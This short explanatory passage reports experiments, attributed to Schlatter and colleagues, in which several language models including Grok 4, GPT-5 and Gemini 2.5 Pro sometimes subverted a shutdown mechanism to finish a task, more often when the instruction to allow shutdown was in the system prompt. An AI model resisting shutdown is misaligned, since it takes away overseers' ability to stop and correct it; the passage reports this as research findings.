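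A trained model may not follow an instruction even when its developers intend that instruction to take priority. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Developers usually intend the system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to take priority over the user's messages. Yet most of the models became more likely to resist shutdown when the researchers put the instruction to allow it in the system prompt instead of the user's message.
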